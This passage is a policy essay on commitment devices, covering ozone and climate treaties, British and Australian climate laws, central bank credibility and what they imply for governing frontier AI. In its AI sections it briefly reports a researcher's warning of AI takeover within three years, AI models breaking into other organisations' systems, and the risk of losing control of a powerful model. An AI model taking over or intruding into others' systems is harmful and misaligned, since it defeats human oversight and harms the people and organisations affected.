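The Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals, which companies used in refrigerators and spray cans. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The treaty took effect less than sixteen months after negotiators finished it, while Kyoto took about seven years. CFCs also warm the planet, and according to an estimate that Barrett cites, by 2007 Montreal had cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

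Montreal's members agreed not to trade these chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. In the ten-country model, a country gains 1.5 by staying out, because it avoids the 2.5 cost of its own cut but gives up the benefit of 1 that the cut would have brought it. Suppose an outsider also loses 0.2 for each member that stops trading with it. A ban by three members then costs an outsider only 0.6, which is too little to make any country join, but a ban by eight costs it 1.6, so the last two countries would rather join.

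Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when a treaty bans trade with non-members, joining becomes attractive once enough others have joined. The difficulty is reaching that point. Montreal's negotiators therefore delayed the start of the treaty until countries accounting for at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. The threat to ban trade was also believable because a ban suited the members, as it would keep CFC production from moving to factories in countries outside the treaty. The members never had to impose the ban.

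From 1990, rich members of the treaty also paid into a fund that covered poorer members' costs, and they had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Payments can help in the model too. A fourth country loses 1.5 by cutting, but its cut is worth 1 to each of the three members, so each could pay it 0.5 and still come out 0.5 ahead. However, each member would rather let the other two pay. Barrett thinks the fund mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut with the problem of getting them to pay.

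It is hard to know how much credit the treaty's design deserves, because the problem was also much easier than climate change. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. The replacements were fairly cheap, and a thinner ozone layer would have caused many deaths from skin cancer. American officials estimated that the United States would gain even if it acted alone. In the model's terms, a cut costs such a country less than 1, so it has no incentive to free ride. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that cheap substitutes persuaded the rich countries to act, and the trade ban and the fund brought in the others.

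Some of the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, the hydrofluorocarbons, were potent greenhouse gases. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that the Montreal Protocol encouraged their use from 1987, and countries agreed to phase them down only decades later.

### Paris and the size of the gap

Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, reports on its progress, and faces no penalty for missing the target. Almost every country has joined. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off in all treaties between breadth, meaning many members, and depth, meaning strict rules. The Paris negotiators chose breadth, largely so that an American president could join without Senate approval, which also meant that a president could leave without it. President Trump took the United States out in November 2020, President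 Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United Nations estimates that this exit, together with new American policies favouring fossil fuels, would add about 0.1°C to global warming, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

The Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the UN Environment Programme's latest annual assessment, published in October. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. Bringing it back to 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, would require emissions to fall from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. If countries kept every pledge, emissions would fall by 5 to 8% by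 2030 and 11 to 15% by 2035. The 2035 pledges cover between a quarter and a third of the cut required.

About a third of countries had not submitted a new pledge, according to the UN summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century (Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action*, 2026). Current policies would lead to 2.8°C, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

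This is roughly what Barrett's model predicts for a treaty that nearly everyone joins. Still, emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015, and by only 0.8% a year from 2016. Defenders of Paris can fairly cite this slowdown and the growth of wind and solar power, which has outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts. The treaty may have helped by showing investors which way governments meant to go. But solar panels would probably have become much cheaper without it, so the slowdown is weak evidence that pledges restrain anyone.

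More recent figures are just as hard to interpret. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels will fall by 0.4% this year, partly because the war in Iran has disrupted the oil supply. It projects that emissions will fall by 1.3% in the United States, which left the treaty this year, and rise by 4.4% in India, which stayed in it.

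### A club with a tariff

The economist William Nordhaus wanted to give Paris-style agreements something like Montreal's trade ban. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions. To get other countries to join, the group would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from outside it. A tariff based on the carbon in each product would be fairer in some ways, but officials would have to work out how every factory got its electricity.

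Nordhaus simulated which regions of the world would join at various carbon prices and tariff rates. Without a tariff, the only stable groups hardly cut emissions, but a small tariff was enough to stabilise a large group that made deep cuts. *Climate Club*, Peterson's entry in a public competition for climate proposals, reports from this work that a 4% tariff could sustain high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne.

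A hypothetical example shows why a small tariff can be enough to make a country join the club at a low carbon price but not at a higher one. Suppose the country exports $200 billion of goods a year to the club. A 4% tariff costs it $8 billion if its exporters bear the whole charge. Joining at $50 a tonne would lead it to cut 200 million tonnes of emissions. These cuts would range in cost from almost nothing to $50 a tonne, averaging about $25, for a total of $5 billion, which is less than the tariff, so the country would join. At $100 a tonne, it would cut perhaps 400 million tonnes at an average of $50. Joining would then cost $20 billion, four times as much, while the tariff would still cost $8 billion, so the country would stay out.

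A club could raise the tariff, but Barrett warns that more severe threats tend to be less believable, and that countries which think the rules unfair may start a trade war. The simulations are also more informative about whether a large club would hold together than about how to start one. A small club has little trade to withhold, and its members have to make all the expensive cuts at home while cheap ones go unused elsewhere. The closest existing measure is the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports such as steel and cement, which applies to goods imported since January 2026. It is meant to prevent leakage by charging importers roughly what European producers pay for their emissions, which is much less than a country would lose under a penalty on all its exports.

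### Is free riding the real obstacle?

Barrett and Nordhaus both treat a country as a single decision-maker. In "Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma" (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that climate policy depends more on conflict within countries, between those who would gain from it and those who would lose, than on free-riding between countries. They took the free-riding account to predict that governments match each other's efforts and do little unless a treaty restrains free riders. They reviewed what governments had done and found support for neither prediction.

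A country can fail to cut emissions for domestic reasons even if acting alone would benefit it. Suppose a cut would bring the country benefits worth 3 units and cost 2.5, but the cost falls on a well-organised coal industry whose losses politicians count double. The politicians then weigh a benefit of 3 against a cost of 5 and do nothing. Promises from other countries would not change this, although compensation for mining regions might.

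Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the evidence cannot count against them. They seem to be right. In the ten-country model, three countries cut emissions and seven do not, and an outsider's best choice is the same however many others cut. The model therefore predicts some action and little matching. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their view in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. They have a point too, because if free-riding theory is consistent with so many patterns of behaviour, its supporters should say what would count as evidence against it.

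The history of the climate treaties gives some support to both the free-riding account and explanations based on domestic politics. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined once in under six years. The party in the White House changed during that time, while the national gains from free riding stayed nearly the same. Canada is a less clear example of the influence of domestic politics. One government ratified Kyoto and another withdrew, but the government that ratified it never adopted the policies it needed to comply. In the bargaining over leakage, governments paid close attention to what other countries were doing, as the free-riding account would suggest.

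*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018) also challenges the standard model, arguing that early action can make later action cheaper, as happened with solar panels. Suppose that in the ten-country model each cut lowers the price of the next by 0.2. After eight countries have cut, the price has fallen from 2.5 to 0.9, and the other two cut without being asked. Cheaper technology then has the same effect as the trade ban, without any need for punishment. The first countries still have to cut at a loss, but domestic politics may make them willing. A government that wants a solar industry, for example, may subsidize one even though foreigners also benefit.

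The EU has made several conditional offers to act on climate change, and the failure of two of them suggests that free riding is not the whole problem, because such offers give other countries a reason to act. At Kyoto, the EU offered to cut its emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it settled for 8%. Barrett recounts that Europe had also offered in 1992 to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did, and dropped the plan when they refused. AI companies that promise to hold back only if their rivals do may also find that such offers change little.

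### How AI compares

*The AI Risk Spectrum* attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, alternative technologies and help for poorer countries. It expects AI to be harder to govern because the technology moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The comparison is less one-sided when each point is considered separately.

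| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before serious harm | Decades | Decades, though some harm has begun | Disputed, from a few years to never |
| Decisive actors | A few chemical companies and their governments | Perhaps a dozen large emitters | A handful of companies, mostly in two countries |
| Can the harm be undone? | Yes, over decades | Partly, over centuries | Often, but perhaps not in the worst cases |
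| Can others see a violation? | Mostly | Mostly | Large data centres yes, their use hardly |
| Substitutes | Cheap and soon available | Increasingly cheap | Few for the most capable models |
| Who gains by going first? | Makers of substitutes | Makers of clean technology | Mainly whoever does not hold back |

The main advantage in governing AI is the small number of actors. If only three countries are involved, a stable group of three includes all of them, rather than leaving out seven of ten. This advantage may not last, because training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year. Having few actors can also slow bargaining. Cihon and colleagues note that talks on a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the others, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI. Like Barrett on climate, they see merit in splitting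 a subject into separate agreements, so that a powerful state can accept some without accepting all.

The ten-country model leaves out rivalry, which makes AI harder to govern. A country that stays out of a climate treaty enjoys its benefits without becoming dangerous to the members. A developer or state that refuses to slow down may take the others' customers or gain a military advantage over them. Suppose each outsider takes 0.5 from every member whenever the members hold back. With three members and seven outsiders, each member gets 0.5 − 3.5 = −3, and the treaty collapses. Members gain from restraint only when more than five of the ten have joined. A few willing countries could usefully start cutting emissions alone, but under this rivalry a small group that starts alone is worse off than if it had done nothing.

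Violations of an AI treaty would also be harder to detect than violations of Kyoto. Barrett could tabulate how far each country was from its Kyoto target because governments publish their emissions and others can check them roughly against fuel use. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The public knows about the AI testing incidents of July 2026 because the companies disclosed them.

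Commitments are more durable when the steps taken under them are hard to reverse. Factories that had switched from CFCs to substitutes had little reason to switch back, so later governments were fairly unlikely to undo each step of the Montreal Protocol. A paused AI training run can restart the same day. The harm from breaking a commitment may also be harder to repair with AI than with climate. A country that misses a climate target can partly make up for it by cutting emissions faster later, although the delay does some damage. If a company loses control of a powerful model, or someone publishes a copy of its weights, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

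The lack of substitutes is probably the largest difference between AI and the ozone case. Narrower systems could replace frontier models for some purposes, but customers and armies want the general ability itself. The closest equivalent to a CFC substitute would be an inexpensive way to make powerful models safe without slowing them down. AI companies would be well placed to develop it, as chemical companies were to replace CFCs, and a treaty would then have much less to enforce. Without it, governments would have to rely more on the Montreal Protocol's other tools. Restricting access to advanced chips is the most likely counterpart to the protocol's trade ban.

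### Harm within three years

The comparison with climate assumes that AI's harms come late. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. If he is right, the main harm from unrestrained AI could come within three years, which would weaken the comparison.

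*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists other researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI, which range from zero to 99.9%. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance of human extinction within a hundred years at 14.4% on average. The people listed often do not define the catastrophe or give a date, so their numbers are not really comparable. Christiano's earlier figure of 46% is less unusual than his new deadline.

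AI has already caused some harm, so not all of its costs are delayed. According to the same survey of risks, the AI Incident Database had documented more than 1,000 cases of actual or narrowly avoided harm by 2025, from crashes of self-driving cars to biased hiring. The lawsuits over children's deaths and the models that broke into other organisations' systems became public around the time of that count or later. These cases are little help in predicting when a catastrophe might come, because most of them involve ordinary products failing in limited ways.

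A three-year horizon would remove some causes of broken promises but not others. Ordinary discounting would hardly matter, since at 5% a year a harm three years away still counts for about 86% of its full size. The people who decide would suffer the harm themselves, unlike the players who would not pay for oak trees. More than two of Christiano's three years fall within the current American president's term, so politicians could not leave the whole problem to a successor. But present bias would still tempt a government to break its promises, because the harm would still be in the future. Rivals who expect decisive systems that soon also have more reason to race for them. There would also be little time for a treaty if it took as long as Kyoto, which by Cihon and colleagues' count needed three years of negotiation and another eight to enter into force.

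Climate policy gives some reason to doubt that governments will act just because harm is close. The UN now calls warming beyond 1.5°C imminent, yet countries have pledged at most a third of the cuts they would need to reverse it. An AI disaster might push governments to act more than a slow rise in temperature does, if it were small enough to learn from. For the larger dangers, governments may hold back more because they doubt the forecasts than because they discount future harm. A minister who gives Christiano's warning a 2% chance of being right will behave much like one who believes it and does not care about 2029, but only the first might change course if the evidence for it grew stronger.

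## National climate laws in Britain and Australia

Governments that join a climate treaty still have to keep their promises at home, through elections and changes of leader. In Britain and Australia, a parliament can repeal almost anything an earlier one passed, so a government that wants to bind its successors can only make repeal unattractive. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 is still in force, although the main opposition party has promised to repeal it. Australia's carbon price lasted from 2012 to 2014.

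### Britain's carbon budgets

The main duty in Britain's Climate Change Act requires a government minister to ensure that the country's net emissions in 2050 are a set percentage below their 1990 level. In 2019 the target rose from 80% to 100%, or net zero. The government must also set five-year limits on total emissions, called carbon budgets, about twelve years in advance. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends a level for each budget. Smeeton, in *Analysis*, explains that the government may choose a different level, but both Houses of Parliament must approve it. The government then decides which policies to use, but it must publish policies capable of meeting the budget and reply to the committee's yearly progress reports.

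Campaigners from Friends of the Earth drafted the original bill in 2005, but Tony Blair's Labour government resisted it. In 2006 the new Conservative leader, David Cameron, who wanted to improve his party's image, published his own draft. Labour gave way within months. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025), a former aide recalled the environment secretary saying that Labour could not be the only major party against such a bill.

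The Commons passed the climate change bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3, according to Power Magazine's *UK ministers OK legally binding targets in climate change bill*. Support was somewhat thinner than that margin suggests. Challen (2008), a Labour MP, complained in a parliamentary motion that far fewer than a third of opposition MPs had voted for the bill at an earlier stage. But in 2019 the Commons accepted the net zero target without objection, as Cuff reported in *Net zero law passes Commons without any objections*.

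Britain emitted the equivalent of 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, half as much as in 1990, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). It met its first three carbon budgets and is well on track to meet the fourth. Almost half of the reduction since 2008 came from electricity, where emissions from coal have fallen to zero. If imported goods, aviation and shipping are included, total emissions have fallen by only about 20% since 1990, according to the National Emergency Briefing's *The UK has made great progress*.

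The next cuts will affect people's cars and boilers. Miliband (2026), the energy secretary, set the seventh carbon budget at 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042, or 107 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of what the country emits now. The sixth budget passed in 2021 without a full Commons debate, but the seventh divided the parties. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that the Commons approved it on 24 June by 329 votes to 93, with every Conservative and Reform UK member who voted opposing it. The day before, the Lords had voted 61 to 60 to express regret about the budget, according to the UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), but this did not block it.

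The Conservatives announced in October 2025 that they would repeal the Act. Their paper *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) blames the Act for high energy bills, lawsuits against roads and runways, and the decline of industry. The party also promises to abolish the committee, which it calls unaccountable. Yet the committee only advises, and in 2006 Cameron wanted to let it adjust the targets itself. The complaint about bills is hard to reconcile with industry figures cited by Smeeton, which put policy costs at 6.5% of a typical energy bill. The party's argument that Britain produces only 1% of the world's emissions is a version of the free-riding problem.

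On 27 November 2026 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, went further by requiring every Conservative candidate at the next election to sign a commitment to repeal (Self, 2026, *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR*). Badenoch said its purpose was "to show the public that we can be trusted". The covenant is itself a commitment device, but the party is using it to promise to undo an earlier commitment. Reform UK, which has promised to "ditch net-zero", uses a similar device in *Our Pledges To You*. Its senior ministers would have to resign if they missed their pledges for the first 100 days, which include removing carbon costs from energy bills.

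### Australia's two-year carbon price

Australia nearly had a cross-party climate law too. Both main parties promised emissions trading at the 2007 election, and in 2009 the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to support the Labor government's scheme. His party replaced him with Tony Abbott by a single vote, and the Senate then rejected the scheme. The Greens voted against it because they thought it was too weak.

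Before the 2010 election, the Labor prime minister Julia Gillard said there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. The election left her without a majority, so she needed the support of the Greens and independents who wanted a carbon price. The House of Representatives passed her Clean Energy Act in October 2011 by 74 votes to 72, and the Senate passed it in November by 36 to 32.

From 1 July 2012, several hundred large Australian emitters paid A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide they released. The price rose to A$24.15 a year later, and a market in tradable permits was due to set it from 2015. The charge raised about A$6.6 billion in its first year. In "Impact of the Carbon Price on Australia's Electricity Demand, Supply and Emissions" (2014), Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo of the Australian National University estimated that the charge increased household electricity prices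 by about 10% and cut emissions from the main electricity grid by 11 to 17 million tonnes over two years. They thought it had done little to change what power companies built, because investors doubted that it would last.

Abbott had made what he called a "blood oath" to repeal the carbon price, and he won the September 2013 election. The Senate voted 39 to 32 for repeal on 17 July 2014.

Gillard's government had tried to give voters a reason to keep the law. It spent more than half of the carbon price revenue on households, mainly through tax cuts and higher pensions. Treasury expected the price to cost the average household A$9.90 a week and the assistance to be worth A$10.10. But compensation gives people a reason to defend a law only if they would lose it on repeal, and Abbott promised to keep most of the assistance while removing the price. On Treasury's figures, repeal would then leave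 the average household almost A$10 a week better off, at least until the government had to make up the lost revenue.

### What makes repeal costly

A company that opposed a law may come to support it after investing to comply. Suppose a rule requires a company to spend $300 million on equipment and then $20 million a year to run it. Before the company buys the equipment, repeal would save it the entire cost. Afterwards, repeal would save it only $20 million a year. If repeal would also let rivals without the equipment enter the market and take $50 million of its yearly profits, the company is better off if the rule stays.

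A tax on each tonne of carbon does not have this effect on a company that keeps polluting. A power station emitting 10 million tonnes owed about A$240 million in the second year of the Australian scheme, and its owner had as much to gain from repeal as before. Tradeable permits might have helped, because the Clean Energy Act made them personal property, and a government that cancelled them might have owed their owners compensation. But companies could not save permits bought at the fixed price for later years, so few held valuable permits when the scheme was repealed.

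When several parties vote for a law, the next government is less likely to want to repeal it. Reporting duties make backsliding visible, but somebody still has to object to it. Courts can do more than expose backsliding if the law sets out a clear duty for them to enforce.

| | Britain's Climate Change Act | Australia's carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that profit | Renewable energy firms, mostly through separate subsidies | Renewable energy firms, but hardly any households |
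| Investments already made | Wind farms and grid connections over many years | Few, because investors expected repeal |
| Cross-party votes | Nearly unanimous until the 2020s | None |
| Duties to report | Yearly reports, which the government must answer | Reviews by an independent authority |
| Courts | Ruled two government plans unlawful | No comparable duty on ministers to enforce |

The High Court ruled in July 2022 that the British government's plan for the sixth carbon budget did not explain in enough detail how it would meet the target. It ruled the replacement plan unlawful in May 2024. Judges could make the government write a better plan, but they could not choose the policies in it or ensure that it met the target.

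### What deserves the credit

The Climate Change Act was easier to sustain than the Australian carbon price because it imposed no direct charge on anyone. Ministers could support a distant target and leave the unpopular measures to others. A closer British equivalent is the carbon tax on power stations that Cameron's government introduced in 2013. It survived, but the government froze its rate from 2016, and the Conservatives now want to abolish it. Britain had also closed most of its coal mines long before 2008, while Australia got most of its electricity from coal and was among the world's largest coal exporters. With only two countries and this many differences, it is hard to say how much any one feature of the laws mattered.

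Comparisons within each country are more informative. In 2014 Australia's Senate voted to repeal the carbon price but refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public bank that lends to renewable energy projects. The government that introduced the carbon price had also set up the bank, which had clients and expected to earn a return. The renewable energy target also survived, although Parliament reduced it in 2015. By then more than a million households had solar panels, many of them installed with help from the target. This fits the idea that beneficiaries protect a policy, but chance also played a part. A new party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer held decisive Senate votes, and it chose to repeal the price and keep the bank.

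Britain's Climate Change Act withstood a modest challenge in July 2014, when the government left the fourth carbon budget unchanged after a review. The chancellor, George Osborne, had secured the review in 2011 because he worried that the budget would hurt industry. The Act allows a government to change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly since Parliament approved it. Ministers who disliked the budget could have tried to amend the Act, but that would have meant a public fight for a fairly small gain.

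The government's present plan also suggests that the legal duty has some effect. Under the Paris Agreement, Britain promised to cut its emissions by at least 68% by 2030. No British court enforces that pledge, and the government admits that its plan falls short of it. The same plan does meet the legally binding carbon budgets on paper, partly because the fourth and fifth budgets are less demanding than the pledge. The Climate Change Committee considers many of the measures for the sixth budget risky or insufficient. So the law may be better at making governments produce plans that meet the budgets on paper than at making them carry those plans out.

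Cross-party agreement probably explains most of the Act's survival so far. No governing party has wanted to repeal it, so it has never faced a government like Abbott's. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May called her party's pledge to repeal the Act a "catastrophic mistake", according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*. The Morning Star reported that the head of the Confederation of British Industry, the main business lobby, also opposed repeal. Neither of them can vote in the Commons, yet if the Conservatives or Reform win the next election, due by August 2029, business support may be the Act's main protection.

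Some of what Britain has done under the Act would outlast it. The closed coal plants are unlikely to reopen, and new wind farms have contracts that guarantee their prices for 20 years. The Conservatives complain that these contracts commit consumers to paying for longer, but that commitment also makes the contracts harder to undo than a target.

### Why long problems produce late action

In *Long Problems*, the political scientist Thomas Hale (2024) gives a general account of these difficulties. The book is about problems whose causes and effects stretch over more than a human lifetime. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Hale identifies three difficulties.

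The "early action paradox" is that governments have to act well before the harm arrives, when the costs are known and the benefits are uncertain. The people who would pay have good reason to obstruct the policy, and they can use the uncertainty to argue against it. In Australia, power companies knew what they owed for each tonne of emissions, but nobody could identify which farmers' crops the policy would save.

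Hale calls the interests of future people "shadow interests", because those people will live with the results but cannot take part in the decision. To partly make up for this, he suggests courts that enforce the rights of future generations, accounting that gives more weight to long-term costs, and citizens' assemblies (Blavatnik School of Government, 2024). He also proposes a ministry for the future, with some protection from short-term pressures. Britain's committee does part of that job, but politicians who dislike its advice can promise to abolish it.

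"Institutional lag" occurs when an institution lasts but stops fitting the problem. For example, Parliament set the fourth and fifth carbon budgets when the target was an 80% cut, so Britain could now meet both and still be behind schedule for net zero. An institution has to be durable enough for people to rely on it and adaptable enough to remain useful, but these aims conflict because any procedure for updating a target gives its opponents a chance to weaken it. The Act handles this fairly well by letting governments change its targets only for certain reasons, such as significant developments in climate science. Rules for AI would need updating far more often, since a limit set twelve years ahead would probably be written for systems nobody still used.

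Hale adds that people look less far ahead as long problems become urgent. In Westminster Brief's record of the June debate, the British minister warned against leaving hard decisions to "another Parliament, another Government or another generation". She spoke on the hottest June day on record, during an energy crisis caused by the war in Iran. The government cited high gas prices as a reason to move to electricity faster, while the Conservatives cited high bills as a reason to repeal the Act.

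A reviewer for the Lowy Institute objects, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review*, that better institutions achieve little if powerful interests can block them, and that institutions can also change for the worse. Australia's carbon price supports this objection. It had an independent authority and a planned move to market pricing, but neither protected it once a government had won an election by promising repeal.

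### When governments invest anyway

Governments sometimes impose costs now for the sake of later benefits. The political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to find out when they do. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), he argued that three conditions must hold. Politicians must feel fairly safe from losing the next election over the policy, expect it to bring large benefits later, and have the institutional capacity to impose its costs on groups that have strong reasons to resist them or shift them onto others.

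In the late 1990s Canada met these conditions and raised contributions to its public pension plan from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003. The Liberal government faced a divided opposition, and according to official forecasts, the existing rate could not pay for future pensions.

Britain in 2008 also seems to fit. Cameron's support made the Act electorally safe for Labour, and the government's Stern Review (2006) had estimated that unchecked climate change would cost at least 5% of the world's output, while preventing it would cost about 1%. Gillard lacked that safety but passed the carbon price because she could not govern without the Greens. Her case suggests that a weak government can also make a long-term investment if its allies insist, though it may be unable to protect that investment afterwards.

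In "Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?" (2012), Jacobs and Scott Matthews studied why voters are less supportive of policies whose benefits are delayed. Their survey experiments described reforms to Social Security, the American public pension, and varied how soon the benefits would arrive. Delay seemed to reduce support mainly because people grew less certain that the benefit would come at all, rather than because they were impatient. In a follow-up study, "Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context" (2017), they found that support for costly public investments depended partly on whether people expected the institutions in charge to deliver.

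These findings are encouraging for designing commitment devices, because a government can do more about distrust than about impatience. Voters who expect politicians to spend the money on something else might accept the same cost if an independent body controlled the money. Still, survey respondents do not have to pay anything, and they may find it more respectable to say they doubt the government than to say they do not want to pay. Australian voters also had a particular reason for distrust, because Gillard had introduced a carbon price after ruling out a carbon tax.

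### Starting small

In "Overcoming the Tragedy of Super Wicked Problems" (2012), Kelly Levin, Benjamin Cashore, Steven Bernstein and Graeme Auld asked how people could constrain their future selves. They called climate change a "super wicked" problem because time is running out, no central authority is strong enough to deal with it, the people trying to solve it are also causing it, and governments irrationally put off acting. A single large policy can provoke a backlash before it has any supporters. They recommended looking for measures that are hard to reverse from the start, become more firmly established over time and gradually win over more of the population.

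Australia's carbon price visibly covered most of the economy from the start and faced strong opposition. Its eventual replacement, the Safeguard Mechanism, tightened gradually, apparently without anyone intending it. The conservative government that had repealed the carbon price began using the mechanism in 2016 to limit emissions from large industrial sites, but the limits were so loose that they constrained hardly anyone. Labor kept the system, and since July 2023 most of the limits have tightened by 4.9% a year. Companies that exceed them must buy credits, so Australia again has a kind of carbon price for about 200 sites.

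Australia's net zero target may not be safe either. Labor put a national target of net zero by 2050 into law in 2022, and in September 2025 it promised to cut emissions by 62 to 70% from their 2005 level by 2035. The Liberals abandoned net zero two months later, so Australia's main parties disagree about the target much as Britain's do.

A small start does not always lead to something larger. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared what happened to American reforms after they passed. Airline deregulation lasted because it changed the industry so much that no remaining coalition could restore the old system. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but the groups that wanted them remained, and Congress gradually gave them new ones. A modest AI law that asks companies to publish documents could be weakened in the same way if it changes neither how they build models nor who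 makes money from them.

### Who might come to defend AI safety rules

The future victims of AI cannot organise, so the defenders of a safety law would probably be people who earn money from it. Auditors are the obvious candidates because they would lose business if the law were repealed, as would the verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license. But auditors are paid whether or not a model becomes safer, unlike wind farms, which earn money by producing electricity that can replace coal. Auditors would therefore defend the requirement for an audit more reliably than they would defend a requirement that the audit be strict, especially if developers choose and pay them.

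In climate policy too, a subsidy can keep its defenders long after people have begun to doubt that it does any good. The Conservative briefing criticises Britain for subsidising electricity from wood shipped from America and burned in Yorkshire, because the rules count it as clean. Environmental groups have made much the same criticism.

Insurers' interests are closer to the public's because insurers lose money when an accident happens. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would give insurers a reason to demand good safeguards, but only up to the amount they might have to pay. Insurance, like liability, would therefore work less well against catastrophes, and insurers can also refuse to cover the largest risks.

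Developers that already comply would be the law's most powerful defenders and also the most likely to entrench themselves. If compliance costs $100 million a year, that is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and half for one with $200 million. The larger company may support the law because it keeps the smaller one out. Exempting small developers, as California does, removes much of that advantage but also part of the large company's reason to defend the law.

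That trade-off may be acceptable if large developers gain from the rule in some other way. For instance, a developer that has spent heavily on securing its model weights would want equally large rivals to bear the same cost. Its interest would match the public's as long as the security worked. If researchers found a cheaper or better method, the developer might resist the change, so the law would need regular review by people who had not made that investment.

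## Central banks and the promise of low inflation

The independent central bank is the best-known example of delegation as a commitment device. In most rich countries, such a bank now sets interest rates, which politicians used to influence much more directly. Economists have worked out the reasons for this arrangement in unusual detail, and a few now apply similar reasoning to dangerous technology.

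### Why a sensible government breaks its promise

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is worth the cost. Builders foresee this and build anyway, and the government pays for flood defences it never wanted. A ban on building would have avoided the expense. The paper was one of two for which Kydland and Prescott won the economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2004).

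Promises of low inflation can fail for the same reason. Workers and employers agree wages based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more people. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) estimated that each 1% of surprise inflation would have been worth about $10 billion to the American government in 1981, more than it earned from creating money that year.

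In their model, the government tries to minimise the loss

(*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. The first term is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises, and the second is the benefit of a surprise. People form their expectations first, and the government then chooses π. A little more inflation adds *a*π to the cost and *b* to the benefit, so the government stops where the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*.

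If *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, the government chooses inflation of 2%. But people can work this out, so they expect 2% and there is no surprise. The country is harmed by inflation and gains nothing from it, so the loss is 4. If people believed a promise of zero inflation and the government kept it, the loss would be zero. Once they believed it, though, the government could raise inflation to 2% and reduce the loss to 4 − 8 = −4. People know this, so they do not believe the promise.

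Nobody in this example is short-sighted. The government wants what the public wants and takes account of the future. Its discount rate does not appear in the answer *b*/*a*, so a more patient government would choose the same inflation. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the failure was "not due to myopia". By the time the government chooses inflation, people have already set their wages, so it has no reason to consider how its choice affects what they expected.

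The government's patience does matter if breaking a promise damages its reputation. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise, people expect 2% inflation for one year and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 4 this year and loses it 4 next year. If it values next year's loss at 90%, the loss counts as only 3.6, so it breaks the promise. A promise of slightly higher inflation would be credible. For a promised rate *r*, the gain from breaking the promise is (2 − *r*)² and the discounted loss is 0.9(4 − *r*²), so the lowest credible rate is about 0.1%. If the government valued next year's loss at only 50%, the lowest would be about 0.7%. At the 90% figure, two years of distrust instead of one would make a promise of zero credible.

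### A stricter banker or a contract

Reputation may not be enough, so Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A banker with an *a* of 10 instead of 2 would choose inflation of 0.4%, and society's loss would fall from 4 to 0.16. But a banker who cared only about inflation would do nothing to create jobs in a recession, when extra jobs are worth more. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight, and that even this banker lets employment vary too much when the economy suffers big shocks.

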